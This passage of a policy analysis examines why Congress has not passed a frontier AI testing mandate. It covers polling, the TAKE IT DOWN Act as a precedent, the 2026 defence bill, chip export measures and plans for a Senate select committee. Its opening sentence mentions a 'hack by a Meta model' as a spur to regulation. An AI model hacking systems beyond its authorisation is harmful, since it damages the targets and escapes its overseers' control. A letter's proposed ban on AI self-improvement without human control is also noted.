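OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the later hack by a Meta model gave Congress examples of what supporters of testing had warned about. Warnings also came from people leaving their posts, such as Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote publicly when he resigned in February that the world was "in peril". By September the heads of some of the largest companies were calling for slower development. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

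Congress has not passed a testing mandate partly because attention to the Hugging Face attack did not favour any particular bill. Each sponsor could cite the attack as proof that Congress should pass their own proposal, whether it dealt with testing, liability or an off switch. The White House could also respond faster than Congress. An accord was signed about ten weeks after the attack was disclosed, and it made the problem look less urgent to members who already preferred voluntary measures.

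Listeners also had reason to doubt the companies' motives in calling for a slower pace. Wimbish and Dayen suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might really want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. A company can have a financial motive and still be right about the danger, but the suspicion made executives less useful allies for a bill's sponsor.

A large majority of Americans favour rules for AI. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

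A member of Congress can agree with all of these respondents and still vote against every testing bill, because "guardrails" could mean the FRONTIER Act, Kennedy's kill switch or the accord. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls from November in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result does not show how many of those voters were thinking about dangerous models and how many about their water supply.

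### A technology bill that passed

Congress can still regulate technology companies, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Its Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, two of the three senators who later negotiated the AI safety plan. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

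The Take It Down Act had several advantages that a testing mandate lacks. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them could describe the harm to Congress, whereas the disasters that frontier tests look for have mostly not happened yet. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, which made it easier for Republicans to support, and large companies including Meta and Google backed it. Its main requirement was simple, and an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce it without anyone first having to decide how to measure danger or who should employ the testers.

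The Take It Down Act did not displace state laws against nonconsensual intimate images, so Congress could avoid the argument about overriding state laws that has divided it over frontier AI. Some civil-liberties groups objected that the act's 48-hour removal rule would lead platforms to remove lawful posts, but few members of either chamber supported them.

The Senate passed an earlier version of this bill in December 2024, but the House did not take it up, and it expired a month later. A testing mandate faces far more opposition, so it would be unusual for one to pass in the same Congress that first took the subject seriously. Still, Republicans imposed duties on technology companies within four months of taking control of both chambers, for a harm they understood and with the president's support, which weakens the argument that they will never do so.

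### The defence bill and the last weeks of the 119th Congress

The annual defence authorisation bill is the best remaining way to pass a testing mandate in 2026, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions*).

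Negotiations over the defense bill already involve AI. Senators had sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Competition law makes rival companies wary of agreeing to limit what they sell, so an exemption could make it easier for them to agree on safety measures or a slower pace, though it would not require them to.

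Bills on chip exports have gone further than those on testing. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip export bills be added to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. One of the three would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

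As the chip bills show, leaders generally want the committees responsible for a subject to agree before they add a measure to the defence bill. For the Senate testing plans, that means at least Cruz and probably Cantwell, who disagree about state laws and about how much testing to require. The text of the bill was due within days, so they had very little time to settle either question.

### Democratic majorities and the proposed select committee

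Democrats will control both chambers from January. Senate Democrats are already debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The subject has also become part of their leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, promises mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee of the two chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

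Senator Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates on 19 November to propose a Senate select committee that would complement the existing committees. The letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) also calls for outside evaluation of AI and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

A new committee's usefulness would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. If it could only hold hearings, the Commerce Committee would still have to write the law, and senators might treat another year of hearings as progress. If it could approve bills, the chairs of existing committees would have a reason to resist because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. Van Hollen's joint committee could at least help the two chambers work from the same facts, but each would still have to pass the bill.

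Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas. Jeffries has promised a wide-ranging investigation into Nvidia and the Commerce Department under Lutnick, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Many of the testing bills would give their most important powers to that department. Democrats who accuse its secretary of abusing his power will probably want judges, independent evaluators or another agency to share those powers, and negotiating these protections will take time.

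Democrats will not have a large enough majority to act alone. Hickenlooper's letter estimates that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto. Four Republican votes are attainable, since Hawley and Blackburn already support some form of compulsory testing, although Blackburn may not be in the Senate to vote because she ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026. Other Republicans will probably still ask for limits on state laws, so Democrats will have to decide what limits they can accept in exchange for votes.
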